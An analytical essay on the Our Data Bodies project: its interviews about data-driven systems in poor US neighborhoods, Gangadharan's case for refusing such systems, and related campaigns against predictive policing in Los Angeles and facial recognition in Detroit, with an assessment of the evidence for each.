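# Our Data Bodies in debates on data justice, refusal and AI harm

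## What Our Data Bodies did and how it understands harm

Our Data Bodies is a research and organizing project that began in the mid-2010s to study how data collection affects poor people in the United States. Its members interviewed residents of marginalized neighborhoods in Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles about the data-driven systems in their lives. These include any system that collects records about people and uses them to sort, score or decide, with or without machine learning, so criminal-record checks and predictive models both count. The project belongs to the field of data justice, which studies and pursues fair treatment in how institutions count, represent and govern people through data. Seeta Peña Gangadharan, one of the project's leaders, later used the interviews to argue that people should be able to refuse data-driven systems.

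### The team, its funders and its present state

Three organizers, one in each city, and two academics coordinated the work. The organizers were Tawana Petty, who directed data justice work at the Detroit Community Technology Project; Mariella Saba of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition in Los Angeles; and Tamika Lewis of the Center for Community Transitions in Charlotte. The academics were Gangadharan, at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE), and Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist at the University at Albany who wrote *Automating Inequality* (2018), a book on how high-tech tools treat the poor. The program entry for *Power Not Paranoia!*, a session at the AMC2017 conference, lists all five.

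Sources differ by a year on when Our Data Bodies began. *Reclaiming our data* (Petty, Saba and colleagues, 2018), the project's interim report, refers to three years of work, which suggests it began in 2015. *Our Data Bodies*, an entry in the online database of the arts organization InterAccess, gives 2016.

The interim report's catalog record lists four funders: the Digital Trust Foundation, the Institute of International Education, the Media Democracy Fund and the Mozilla Foundation. According to LSE's project page, *Our Data Bodies*, the Digital Trust Foundation came out of a class-action lawsuit against Facebook and funds work on online privacy and security. Some of the money for a project that questions Big Tech therefore came from a Big Tech company through the courts.

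The project later became smaller and more international. InterAccess describes a collective of four in the US, the UK and "SA", which had begun to build coalitions in South Africa. The project still has a sponsor and a public presence in 2026, but it is unclear whether it is still active. Its sponsor, the Detroit nonprofit Allied Media Projects, has a page titled *Our Data Bodies (ODB)* that calls it a "research and organizing initiative" and takes donations for it. The page gives no dated event, training or publication, so it is weak evidence of new work.

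### A system of this kind: the queue for housing in Los Angeles

An automated decision system is software that makes or materially shapes a decision about a person. Los Angeles uses one, the Coordinated Entry System, to help decide which homeless people get subsidized housing. The system, which Eubanks discusses in her book, does not require machine learning. A person who needs a home answers a survey, and the answers are turned into a vulnerability score that is stored in a database. KCRW's *Karen Bass introduces new system for homeless housing* explains that people with higher scores are placed higher on the housing list.

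The city and county had a decent reason to build the system. Marc Tousignant of Enterprise Community Partners, a housing nonprofit, told KCRW that the older approach favored whoever could best navigate the housing bureaucracy. Since 2012 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development has also required communities that take its money to standardize their assessments and put the most vulnerable first, according to a university study of the Los Angeles surveys, *CESTTRR Final Report 2023* (2023). Los Angeles chose a survey called the VI-SPDAT, with separate versions for families and for young people.

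*L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing Gives Black and Latino People* (2023), an investigation by the technology news outlet The Markup, drew on more than 130,000 of these surveys going back to 2016. It found that White people scored in the "high acuity" band, meaning most in need, more often than Black people did, and that the gap held from year to year. Black people made up about 9 percent of the county's population in 2022 and 30 percent of its more than 65,000 homeless residents. Staff were also told in an information packet not to volunteer the score or explain the scoring, so a person low on the list might never have learned why.

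Algorithmic harm is damage to people from the use of an automated decision system, whether or not the system works as designed. The example most readers will know is a skewed score, and its obvious remedy is a better score. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, the agency in charge of scoring unhoused people's vulnerability, acknowledged "troubling racial disparities" and brought in researchers from two universities. The result, according to an April 2026 notice for a *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*, is a 19-item survey that has replaced the old one for adults. The change began with adults, although The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024) noted that the disparities had been even greater in the version for people under 25. Raman, a local politician, told the outlet she would withhold judgment until data showed how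 the changes affected who gets housed. That seems the right test, since a fairer score matters to an applicant only if it leads to a fairer allocation of homes.

Control of the system is shifting too. Schrank (2026), in *LA County to take over homeless count from LA Homeless Services Authority*, reported that an October 2026 vote moved much of the region's homelessness response to county officials. Two weeks later, the county was also chosen to manage the data, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Region Homeless Entity Awards LA County as Data Lead* (2026). A tentative deal between the city and county would let the city administer placement into the supportive housing it funds, according to an announcement from the mayor's office carried by Newsroom America.

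### What the interviewees described

The project's main evidence is a set of long interviews with residents of the three cities' most historically marginalized neighborhoods. Petty and colleagues reported nearly 135 interviews in 2018, and Gangadharan reported nearly 140 a year later in *Technologies of control and our right of refusal*. The team also ran workshops and community gatherings, and talked with residents about the stories it had collected. This is community-centered research, in which the people affected help set the questions, interpret the findings and use the results.

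People who fear the welfare office or the police may speak frankly only to someone they trust, and a local organizer is more likely to earn that trust than a visiting academic. But the interviewers were also campaigners with firm views about surveillance, and they worked through local organizations and support networks. This may have shaped who came forward and which stories they told, and that influence is hard to separate from the benefit of trust.

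Several patterns recurred across the cities. People gave up personal information because they could not otherwise get basic necessities. They felt insecure and targeted. They talked about families split up by incarceration, detention, deportation or foster care, and about surveillance that tracked them throughout. Some were resigned to this, while others resisted. Old records continued to affect them, whether those records were wrong or described something they had since put behind them.

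The interviewees also wanted both privacy and the chance to "be seen and heard as whole human beings," which can seem incompatible. The housing queue in Los Angeles helps show why someone would want both. Applicants risk a lower score if they keep a hardship private, but telling everything reduces them to a number on a list. The interviewees seem to have wanted recognition that did not depend on such exposure.

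Gangadharan quotes one person from each city at some length. Jill, in Charlotte, had pleaded guilty to passing worthless checks in 2003. Almost fifteen years later, she had found only temporary or contract work, and she blamed the conviction: "it's still held against me, and it still hinders me." Other Charlotte interviewees were also looking for steady work and felt marked by a criminal record or a credit score. Many of them had not benefited from the city's growth.

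Bebop lived in Detroit, where the interviews took place in the long aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis. Bebop had gone through a foreclosure, a bankruptcy and a utility shutoff, which were all on record, "out there for everybody to see," while Bebop was trying to provide for children and grandchildren. Detroiters told the team that predatory lenders, and even the state, profiled and exploited them for being in debt.

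The Los Angeles interviewees were mostly unhoused, in temporary encampments or in public housing, and many felt that social services watched their every move. Mika described an annual review in public housing, in which residents who had already qualified had to go through something like a new application and "reassure them that you are poor." Mika concluded that the process existed to keep residents where they were.

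It is difficult to say how much of this software causes. A housing authority could run Mika's annual review on paper, and the rule that ties a home to continued poverty would do just as much harm. An employer in 1975 could have turned Jill away after phoning the courthouse. Databases plausibly make such checks cheaper and more routine, so that an old conviction matters in more places, but an interview with Jill can't separate that effect from the employer's policy, because she sees only that she did not get the permanent job.

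### Harm as a cycle

Petty and colleagues describe their interviewees' experiences as a cycle of injustice and a feedback loop. Gangadharan writes of a "cycle of disadvantage" that technology makes worse. These terms alone don't explain how the cycle works, but the interviews suggest roughly the following mechanism.

A person who needs work, housing or benefits has to hand over information to be considered for them. An institution stores the information, including records of earlier trouble such as a conviction or an unpaid debt. Other institutions see those records and treat the person as a risk or a target, so she ends up with the temporary job, the predatory loan or the closer supervision. This leaves her poorer and less secure, which makes another crisis more likely, and that crisis creates a new record. Harm in this sense is the cumulative loss of means and freedom to choose as records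 of past hardship pass between institutions and help to cause more hardship.

An auditor of an algorithm looks for a different kind of harm, checking whether one system's outputs are wrong or are worse for one group than for another, as The Markup did with the housing scores. Jill's case would pass such an audit, because she did plead guilty and an accurate background check would return the same conviction to every employer who asked. Bebop's foreclosure and bankruptcy also happened. Mika could still be penalized for earning more even if the review measured her income exactly.

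The two ideas also call for different remedies. If the problem is a biased score, the city can fix the survey, as Los Angeles has tried to do. On the project's view, a better survey would still make people trade intimate information for a place in a queue, and it would add no homes. Defenders of the Coordinated Entry System reasonably answer that as long as there are fewer homes than people who need them, somebody has to choose, and choosing by need is kinder than choosing by who can keep up with the paperwork. The idea of a cycle doesn't refute that answer, but it draws attention to other matters, such as how long the records last and which other agencies can see them. A city could change these and still rank people by need.

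The interviews give the strongest support to the early stages of the cycle. Jill and Mika both describe having to satisfy an institution about their past or their poverty, and both describe how this hurt them. There is less evidence for the step that completes the cycle, in which the treatment a person receives produces the next damaging record. None of the three people quoted describes the full cycle. Bebop comes closest, with a foreclosure, a bankruptcy and a shutoff, but one debt can lead to another even when data plays no part. To establish that the cycle occurs, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, or compare people whose old records get sealed with similar people whose records stay open.

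In the interim report, Petty and colleagues write that data stays with their interviewees far longer than it does with more advantaged groups. That may well be true, but they interviewed people in marginalized neighborhoods, and the comparison also requires data on more advantaged groups. Some 140 interviews in chosen neighborhoods also cannot show how many Americans lose work or housing in this way. A nationally representative survey might have, and LSE describes one as part of the original design, but the findings in the interim report's abstract and Gangadharan's text come from interviews.

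### The Digital Defense Playbook

The team had always meant to turn its research into a tool for popular education, which starts from what participants already know from their own lives. The result was the *Digital defense playbook* (Gangadharan, Petty and colleagues, 2018), a workbook with English and Spanish editions. It contains guidelines for running workshops and group activities, tip sheets, reflection pieces and stories from the three cities.

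Allied Media Projects describes how the workbook came together. Lewis attended a conference in 2017 and, with the words of Charlotte interviewees in mind, compiled quick tips about data and algorithmic systems. In Los Angeles, Saba had spent a year connecting conversations among the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, the Los Angeles Community Action Network and residents of Skid Row, a neighborhood with a large homeless population. "Power Not Paranoia", the approach to community defense at the center of the workbook, grew out of these conversations. Later that year, Petty, Gangadharan and Lewis took drafts to another event and found that engineers and academics who rarely dealt with social justice work also responded to them.

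The activities use analogies and everyday scenarios so that a group can discuss, without technical vocabulary, how institutions share and analyze data. The facilitator aims to help the group talk about data collection and confront it in ways that ease the emotional and physical toll of profiling by the police, the welfare office, hospitals or commercial predators. The group should then use those conversations to build collective strength. This attention to the toll fits the project's idea of harm. Dread of the next review or background check wears people down even when the decision goes their way, and an audit of the decision would miss it.

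Gangadharan and colleagues also hoped the workbook would bring out "the differences between being safe and being secure." The distinction is clearest in Detroit, where Petty's organization studied Project Green Light, a police program built on live camera feeds from local businesses. The organization concluded, according to Detroit Community Technology Project's *Data Justice* page, that institutions with a security or surveillance mindset tend to make already marginalized residents less safe. More cameras can increase security, in the sense of surveillance and control, while giving the people being watched more to fear. Safety, as Our Data Bodies understands it, depends on trust between neighbors and on whether people can meet their needs.

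Training followed publication. In *Confronting Data Capitalism*, Lewis, under the name Tamika Blu, told Dillahunt that a series for trainers was about to start. The Detroit organization lists workbook trainings among its activities, and civictech.guide's *Our Data Bodies*, an undated directory entry, mentions virtual sessions that taught community organizers to fight technologies such as facial recognition. How much the sessions changed is unclear. Allied Media Projects calls the tools "tried-and-tested" but doesn't give attendance figures or say what participants did differently afterwards.

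## Technologies of control and the right to refuse them

Before she argued for refusal, Gangadharan spent years campaigning for universal internet access. In 2011, while she was promoting broadband at a think tank in Washington, DC, an instructor teaching computer skills to low-income adults told her about a student who had never been online. As an exercise, the student searched for her own name online, and the first result was an arrest record from years before. Gangadharan told this story in her 2019 TEDxLondon talk. She still believed in access, but she had begun to ask what it would take for people to be "digitally included on our own terms."

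"Technologies of control" is her name for data-driven systems that let institutions limit people's choices and power over their own lives. Refusal means declining to accept such a system on the terms offered, alone or collectively. The talk and an article she wrote for an LSE blog make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Data-driven systems govern access to basic goods such as education, health care and housing.
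2. For people who are already disadvantaged, these systems work as control.
3. Fairer algorithms, more diverse technologists and the breakup of large firms would leave the important choices with elites.
4. People already refuse these systems in everyday ways.

Gangadharan concludes that society should protect refusal and help people organize it. This conclusion also needs a moral assumption, because refusing something, such as paying a parking fine, does not in itself give people a right to refuse it. She assumes that everyone deserves to be treated as a dignified human being, and that refusal is about choice, "so we can lead lives we value."

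### Control and the price of saying no

Most people don't realize how far digital systems govern access to public services, according to the published summary of Gangadharan's talk. One of her examples, the housing queue in Los Angeles, is hard to dispute. But when these systems govern access, refusing them can mean losing the service. Mika, the public housing tenant, could have declined the annual review but might well have lost the apartment. Gangadharan's call for civil disobedience doesn't solve this problem, because people who practice it traditionally accept the penalty.

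In *Informed Refusal*, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin (2016) describes informed refusal as the counterpart of informed consent. A patient or research subject who understands a procedure turns it down. One of her cases concerns genetic ancestry tests for asylum seekers in the UK. Those who refused risked deportation, so the objections she reports come from other people speaking on their behalf. She argues that institutions should build in the option to refuse, so that vulnerable individuals don't have to challenge authority alone.

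A housing agency might make refusal possible by letting a tenant prove her eligibility to a caseworker on paper, without being entered in a shared database or risking her home. That would take staff time, and the paper route could easily become the slower one. It would also do nothing for people who have no home. As Benjamin points out, people can refuse only what they have been offered, and those far down a housing queue are still waiting for an offer.

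The claim that these systems control people is harder to assess. Gangadharan cites the subprime loans that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. Lenders mined demographic data and used data brokers to find areas, mostly Latino and African American, where they could sell risky loans. People with little support then struggled most to recover. This shows that institutions can use data to exploit people, but not that human officials treat them better. In *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination*, Gangadharan and Niklas (2019) quote an antipoverty advocate who said that staff in public employment services already "behaved kind of like computers," but that there had at least been hope because the staff were still human beings.

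Automation may also improve on the human process it replaces. The housing score in Los Angeles replaced a process that favored people who could best navigate the bureaucracy, and the score's biases don't prove that the old process was fairer. But automation can also do serious damage. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used software called MiDAS to detect unemployment fraud and wrongly accused many people.

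A sensible applicant might therefore prefer the algorithm in one office and a person in another, and a right to refuse would let her choose. But refusal can also affect other people. If a child-protection agency used a risk score, a parent under investigation might have good reason to refuse it, even if the score would help protect the child. Gangadharan's argument is about control over one's own life, so it is weaker when refusing could harm someone else.

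### Why fairer systems would not be enough

Experts usually respond to failures like Michigan's by asking for better data, fairer algorithms or more responsible companies. Gangadharan objects in the LSE article that such proposals, like the breakup of network monopolies, "concentrate power and choice in tech elites and political elites." Designers decide what counts as fair and regulators decide which firms to split, but the people whose data a system uses still can't reject it.

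Her work with Jędrzej Niklas, then a colleague at LSE, supports part of this. They interviewed 30 representatives of 28 European civil society organizations between August 2017 and March 2018. They argue that fairness has several competing meanings, and that remedies for discrimination also require laws, institutional policies and changes in how people behave. Their interviewees described a local Swedish police register of Roma people that grew to cover the whole country, and a Polish city's attempt to build a database of homeless people that shelters, courts and police could use. In Britain, a data-sharing agreement between the Home Office and the health service led many migrants to avoid medical care. None of these cases involved sophisticated automation, so a fairer algorithm would not have fixed them.

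In *Terms of inclusion*, Hoffmann (2020) likewise doubts that including more people in data systems will remedy the harm. But the interviews give less support to the claim about elites. Exclusion from political decisions hardly came up, perhaps because Gangadharan and Niklas had spoken to professional organizations instead of social movements. They call this omission a blind spot. For welfare systems, interviewees wanted humans in the loop and saw participatory design as a possible way forward.

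Gangadharan's point about breakups is also open to question. Competition can make refusal easier by giving people somewhere to go when they leave a social network, but it wouldn't help a tenant with only one housing authority.

The European interviews also contain a serious objection to refusal. Antipoverty and human rights groups said that a lack of data made marginalized people more marginalized, because advocates need figures to argue for equal treatment. One interviewee said that people of African descent and Muslims push for data collection because "their realities are ignored." In *Between Antidiscrimination and Data*, Gangadharan and Niklas (2018) call such figures equality data and treat them as something human rights groups can build on. If the poorest residents stay out of a city's records, the city may budget for fewer of them.

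One person supported data collection on the condition that the data be anonymous and that people categorize themselves and agree to take part. Under those terms, someone could join a count of homeless residents and still refuse to have a file on her shared between agencies. This is probably the best available compromise, but a voluntary count will tend to miss the people who trust the government least.

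### Everyday refusal and its relatives

According to Gangadharan, many of the people Our Data Bodies interviewed were already practicing refusal. "I don't think I've surrendered," said Sam, a Detroiter. Some went to "staggering lengths" to correct data that miscategorized them. Others put misleading data into systems to confuse them, or left social media to avoid targeting and abuse. Gangadharan also counts efforts to restore human relationships and redistribute resources as refusal.

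These acts have less in common than the word "refusal" suggests. Correcting a record makes a database more accurate, which arguably helps the system work, and it didn't help Jill, whose conviction was real. Misleading data may confuse an advertiser, but on a benefits form it could lead to a fraud charge. People can't leave a credit bureau as easily as they can leave a social network. Whatever one person does, the system still runs on everyone else's data. Gangadharan seems to accept this, since she writes that turning individual acts into something organized "will take great effort."

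Opting out has the same weakness, because it uses an option that the operator provides and leaves the system in place for others. James, Hynes and colleagues (2023), in *From access and transparency to refusal*, argue that the issues are "fundamentally social rather than individual." They discuss street poles that cities fit with cameras, Wi-Fi and sensors. A resident who declines to connect to the Wi-Fi still has to walk past the cameras.

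Not using a technology doesn't always mean objecting to it, since someone without a smartphone may be unable to afford one. A person can also refuse while continuing to use a service. Benjamin describes Sethe Hart, whose family had attended a sickle cell clinic for fifteen years. When a specialist recommended an inhaler for her granddaughter, Hart decided that they would walk every day instead to build up the girl's breathing. She also turned down every study that staff proposed, but still planned to return for the next appointment. Readers often miss this distinction between refusal and non-use. In *For the Moment, I Am Not Scrolling*, Karppi quotes Adi Kuntsman, who complains that people mistake research on digital refusal for a call "to live in the woods."

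Activists can also refuse to treat data as the main form of proof. Andrus, Ghoshal and Dasgupta (2025), in *From Data Activism to Activism in a Time of Data-Centrism*, recall a 2022 Seattle panel against ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to detect gunshots. Speakers explained why the city shouldn't trust such systems, and then one of them defended a community alternative by saying "the data doesn't lie." Andrus and colleagues contrast this with what they call the "generative epistemological refusal" of Seattle activists who challenge the city's data-driven view of homelessness by publicizing what people see on the ground. This approach can preserve details that a spreadsheet leaves out, although a council that wants numbers may find testimony easier to ignore.

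Gangadharan's use of the term "refusal" has widened. The book chapter *Digital exclusion* (Gangadharan, 2020) presented refusal as a form of politics. In a 2021 talk, *Technological refusal*, she distinguished between collective opposition, non-adoption and individual resistance. She added refusals inside the technology industry, such as walkouts by Google workers over Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage, and questioned whether all these refusals have something in common.

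That question applies to one of Gangadharan's own examples, which she describes in Responsible Data's *Technological Refusal When Our Bodies Are at Stake*. Ocado, a British online grocer, planned a delivery depot directly behind her children's primary school, and residents feared noise, air and light pollution. In late 2020 the local council revoked the company's planning license, a court upheld the decision, and Ocado moved to appeal. Gangadharan saw in the residents the same fighting response she knew from Our Data Bodies, but they were objecting to trucks more than to data. The case is perhaps most useful for showing what refusal needs in order to work, since the residents could turn to a public body with the power to stop the project, while Jill had no such body to petition about her background checks.

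### What the law lets people refuse

The best-known legal protection is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An institution can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human review and contest the result.

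The word "solely" limits the right, because a decision usually falls outside Article 22 if an official plays a meaningful part in it. The EU's Court of Justice made this limit harder to exploit in December 2023, when it ruled against the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of conditions under which institutions may automate decisions, which would move it further from a right to refuse.

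California's privacy regulator finalized rules in September 2025 that let residents opt out when a business uses automated decision-making technology for significant decisions about housing, jobs, lending, education or health care. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business generally doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone with authority to overturn the decision. Businesses already using such tools have until January 1, 2027 to comply, so in early December 2026 residents are still waiting for much of this protection.

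The California rules cover larger for-profit businesses and exclude government agencies, so they don't apply to Mika's housing authority or the Los Angeles police. Neither law would do much for a job applicant like Jill if a manager read an accurate criminal record and turned her down. Where the rights apply, they mostly entitle one person to a different procedure, but they don't let a neighborhood reject a system.

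### Organized refusal: predictive policing in Los Angeles

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a partner of Our Data Bodies from the start, tried to get rid of whole systems. Its main targets were two police programs, Operation LASER and PredPol. LASER began in one part of the city in 2011 and had spread to 16 of the department's 21 areas by the time the city's police inspector general examined it. Analysts gave people points for gang membership, parole or probation, and a history of violent crime or handgun arrests. They added a point for each recent "quality police contact." Each area was supposed to list its 12 highest scorers as "Chronic Offenders" and give officers bulletins with their photographs, addresses and vehicles. LASER also directed patrols to crime hot spots, as did PredPol, commercial software that predicted crime in 500-by-500-foot plots.

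Gangadharan treats the campaign as a model of organized refusal. The Coalition researched the programs, filed public records requests and sued the city when it refused them. By 2016 its members were going to the Police Commission every week to disrupt business. Academic allies questioned whether the research behind PredPol was reliable and pointed to conflicts of interest. In a 2018 report, according to Courthouse News, the Coalition argued that the tools relied on data from racial profiling and made communities less safe. It also demanded an audit. The commission heard from the Coalition at a special meeting that July and ordered a review in August.

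The resulting Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found that 44 percent of listed offenders with detailed scores had no arrests for violent crime or only one. Two of the eight areas inspectors visited did not use the points. Only four sent letters telling people that the police had singled them out, so many of those on the list had no chance to object.

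Some findings did not support the critics. Latino and Black people made up 84 percent of the active list, about the same as their 83 percent share of arrests for serious violent crime, although arrests also depend on where police look. Most people on the list had few or no recorded contacts with officers. The firm that helped design LASER credited it with a fall in homicides in the pilot area from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. But the sample was small, the firm had an interest in the result, and the inspector general warned against drawing strong conclusions from the crime figures.

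The police had suspended the offender program in August 2018 and were working on a revised version with narrower selection, disclosure and appeals, close to what a reformer would request. In April 2019 the chief scrapped the program instead, in a memo that MyNewsLA described as a response to the audit. Police Magazine (2019) reported that he was also giving in to criticism from privacy groups. The Coalition's influence is fairly clear, because it had pressed for the audit.

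It is harder to say why the police dropped PredPol in April 2020. In a memo, they cited the pandemic's effect on the budget. The Coalition's Hamid Khan told BuzzFeed News that the decision was "clearly the community rising up," and in Black Agenda Report the Coalition took credit for ending both programs. Techdirt's *LAPD's Failed Predictive Policing Program The Latest COVID-19 Victim* (2020) was more skeptical and treated the end of PredPol as a temporary budget cut. Both explanations may be partly right. After eight years the police still could not measure the software's effect on crime, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. The lack of proven benefit and the weekly protests would both have made PredPol easier to cut.

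Other programs replaced them, and Inverse, reporting on a Coalition study, found that they largely shared the old flaws. By 2026 the campaign had moved on to license plate readers. Flock Safety had 138 of these cameras in the city, and the police stopped working with the company in July over how it handled data. Fajardo (2026) noted in *LAPD suspends Flock Safety surveillance contract over data privacy disagreements* that activists had also been pressing for this. Days later the Police Commission backed a halt to new cameras and related contracts until the city had gathered more public input and reassessed its vendors, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026). The police defended the technology, saying that alerts had helped them recover 337 stolen vehicles in two months.

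ABC7 Los Angeles' *Opponents and privacy advocates react after LAPD ends its contract with Flock* (2026) reported that the department left open the possibility of a new deal with Flock. Two other companies supply the department with plate-reader technology or services. Stop LAPD Spying Coalition organizers wrote in an August meeting notice, *DATA DRIVEN POLICING* (2026), "We know LAPD won't stop trying to surveil us." A week later, they said in *WEEKLY UPDATE 08/31* (2026) that they were extending the fight to real-time crime centers, which pool plate-reader records with other live data.

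## Links to other organizations and use in the AI-ethics literature

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition helped run Our Data Bodies, so its campaigns are weak evidence that the project influenced anyone else. Other organizations may share people with the project, appear at the same events, cite its work, or adopt one of its ideas or methods. Adoption is the best evidence of influence but the hardest to show, because groups that worry about the same systems often arrive at the same ideas independently, and organizers who change jobs can bring ideas with them without citing the source.

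Detroit is the clearest case of the project's ideas being adopted, though often by the people who had developed them.

### Detroit's campaign against police facial recognition

Project Green Light, the Detroit police camera program, began on January 1, 2016 with live feeds from eight gas stations. By June 2019 it had more than 550 locations, including churches and reproductive health centers, according to *A Critical Summary of Detroit's Project Green Light and its Greater Context* (Urban, Yesh-Brochstein et al., 2019). Petty was one of the report's four researchers, and the Detroit Community Technology Project, where she worked, published it.

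In late 2017 Detroit signed a three-year contract worth more than $1 million for facial recognition software. It had asked for a system that could search faces on at least 100 live video feeds at once. The police compared faces with a state collection that, according to the vendor, held 8 million criminal photographs and 32 million from the motor vehicle department. A Detroiter with no criminal record could therefore turn up as a match. Residents learned about the software only in 2019.

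Urban and colleagues used the Our Data Bodies interviews to describe what the community thought of Project Green Light, Detroit's camera program. They reported that people in Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles wanted others to see them but didn't want to feel watched. One interviewee said, "I mean your face is not even your own anymore." The interviews are weak evidence of local opinion about the program because many of the interviewees lived in Charlotte or Los Angeles, and the research questions concerned personal data in general. A survey of Detroiters would have been a better guide to how many opposed the cameras.

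The report's critique of the crime figures is stronger and doesn't depend on the interviews. The city credited the program with a 48 percent fall in violent crime at the first eight sites since 2015. Urban and colleagues pointed out that nobody had compared participating businesses with similar ones outside the program, and that crime in Detroit had been falling for years. The figures therefore can't establish whether the cameras helped.

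Urban and colleagues write that Brandi Collins-Dexter of the racial justice group Color Of Change also read the project's interim report into the congressional record. Her written testimony to a House committee (Collins-Dexter, 2019) covered many other digital harms, including more than 200 apps and services that a stalker could use to track someone. Being in the record gave the project's interviews a national audience, but it is unclear whether any lawmaker acted on them.

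### How the ideas traveled with Petty

Data for Black Lives is a movement of activists, organizers and mathematicians who want to use data science to improve Black people's lives. Petty became its national organizing director during her 2019–2021 fellowship at Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab. Stanford PACS's fellowship profile, *Tawana Petty*, describes her as still co-leading Our Data Bodies at the time. She saw the new job as a larger version of her work in Detroit.

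Petty carried two of the project's ideas into her work elsewhere. Her Stanford research aimed to stop people from confusing safety with security, a distinction the project had already drawn in its workbook. The other idea was the wish to "be seen" without being watched. *Riverwise*, a Detroit magazine that Petty co-founded, called its special issue on surveillance "Detroiters Want to Be Seen, Not Watched," and Data for Black Lives used the heading "Our Journey to Be Seen" in its account of the Detroit campaign. These groups adopted the idea, but Petty was involved in all of them, so it is difficult to say how far it would have spread without her.

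The movement's Detroit hub names Our Data Bodies as one of 16 organizations it planned to keep working with. Petty had a role in several of the others, including *Riverwise* and the Detroit Digital Justice Coalition, so the list makes the network look wider than it was. Our Data Bodies was one of several sources of research for the campaign. The hub also credits lawyers at Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology with encouraging the organizers to read Gender Shades, a study that found face-analysis software performed worst on darker-skinned women. Georgetown had published a report on surveillance in Detroit before Urban and colleagues finished theirs.

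### What the Detroit campaign won

The campaign soon won some restrictions. In 2019 the police changed their policy to ban facial recognition on live feeds, so they could no longer use it to follow people through the streets in real time. They also had to send weekly reports to the Board of Police Commissioners, a civilian oversight body. Officers who misused the software could lose their jobs or face charges. Data for Black Lives credits these changes to public pressure, which is plausible because they came soon after the protests.

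According to Data for Black Lives, the weekly reports then gave the organizers new evidence that the police had used the technology only on Black people. Detroit is majority-Black, so a high proportion would be expected, but that doesn't easily explain why there were no exceptions. The city council still approved another $220,000 to extend the software contract.

In early 2020 the organizers turned to the commission revising the city charter. They drafted a Detroiters' Bill of Rights that would restrict facial recognition and other surveillance, prohibit water shutoffs, limit water bills to 3 percent of household income and strengthen protections for immigrants and disabled people. The wrongful arrests of Robert Williams and Michael Oliver and the protests after George Floyd's murder helped open talks with two council members. The revised charter included versions of many of the proposals.

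This package fits the project's understanding of harm, in which a person's trouble with data is hard to separate from her trouble with water bills or housing. But it also gave opponents more to attack. The mayor and the deputy finance chief said the charter would cost too much, and one council member warned that the city wouldn't be able to pay for pensions. In August 2021 voters rejected the charter by about two to one. The result is weak evidence of what they thought of facial recognition, since someone who wanted a ban could still have voted no to protect a pension.

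The police accepted tighter limits in June 2024, when the city settled a lawsuit that Williams had brought with the American Civil Liberties Union. Officers may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition match. The lawsuit led to this change more directly than the campaign did, although years of organizing had made the wrongful arrests harder for the city to ignore. The campaign wanted a ban, but the settlement still let the police use the technology.

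Data for Black Lives has continued its wider opposition to such systems. Its November 2024 conference included a session titled "No More Data Weapons," a slogan from the Detroit campaign. Petty has moved on to other work, and her speaker profile for Socialism 2026, a political conference, lists Our Data Bodies among her past roles. She directed policy and advocacy at the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias and other harms from AI, and held a Just Tech fellowship from the Social Science Research Council from 2023 to 2025. She now runs Petty Propolis, an artist incubator she founded. If the project's ideas reached other organizations mainly through her, new links may be less likely.

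### The Data Justice Lab and shared events

The Data Justice Lab, a research group founded at Cardiff University, studies how data-driven systems affect social justice. Its links with Our Data Bodies are mostly shared events. Eubanks gave one of three keynotes at the lab's launch in March 2017, according to Cardiff University's *Data Justice Lab launched* (2017). The announcement listed her affiliation as New America, a think tank, and didn't mention Our Data Bodies.

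At the lab's launch, co-director Lina Dencik warned that institutions could use data to deny communities services and opportunities, or to target and exploit them. People whom Our Data Bodies interviewed in Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles described similar experiences. But the lab's founders didn't need Our Data Bodies to arrive at this concern, because they could build on the lab's existing research, including Arne Hintz's work on surveillance and citizenship and Dencik's study of how police used social media to monitor domestic extremism and disorder.

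The call for papers for the lab's first Data Justice conference, in May 2018, listed Gangadharan as a confirmed speaker alongside Solon Barocas, a leading researcher on fairness in machine learning. The organizers wanted activists as well as academics to attend, and planned workshops on methods, policy and design. Her invitation suggests that they valued her work, but it isn't evidence of how they used it.

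The lab came closer to the project's concerns in *Civic Participation in the Datafied Society*, in which Hintz, Dencik and colleagues (2022) examined how citizens could influence public bodies' use of data. One case study covered software that British local authorities used to sort benefit claims by risk. The authorities rarely consulted the public about it, and most seemed to think they didn't need to. Hintz and colleagues also found that citizens' juries and similar exercises could produce detailed proposals on technical subjects, but the organizers kept control of the agenda and could use the exercises to legitimize plans they had already made.

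Two other findings are especially close to the experience of Our Data Bodies. Campaigners told the researchers that digital rights groups and social justice groups tended to work separately, which made it harder to reach the people affected. The researchers also concluded that data literacy tools can have a significant impact when particular communities create or use them for their own collective needs. The project's workbook would have been a natural example, but in their executive summary Hintz and colleagues mention a case study of Data for Black Lives instead and don't name Our Data Bodies. Petty worked for Data for Black Lives during part of their research, so some of her ideas may have reached the lab indirectly, but the summary doesn't credit her with any.

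The lab is still active. About 200 scholars attended its fourth conference in June 2026, according to Cardiff University's *Leading critical data and AI scholars gather in Cardiff* (2026). Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, argued in a keynote that people should ask whether the unaccountable power of AI firms is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is "good." Gangadharan had similar doubts about making algorithms fairer while leaving elites in charge. The university's account doesn't mention anyone from Our Data Bodies, so the firmest links between the project and the lab remain the events of 2017 and 2018.

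### AI Now and *Automating Inequality*

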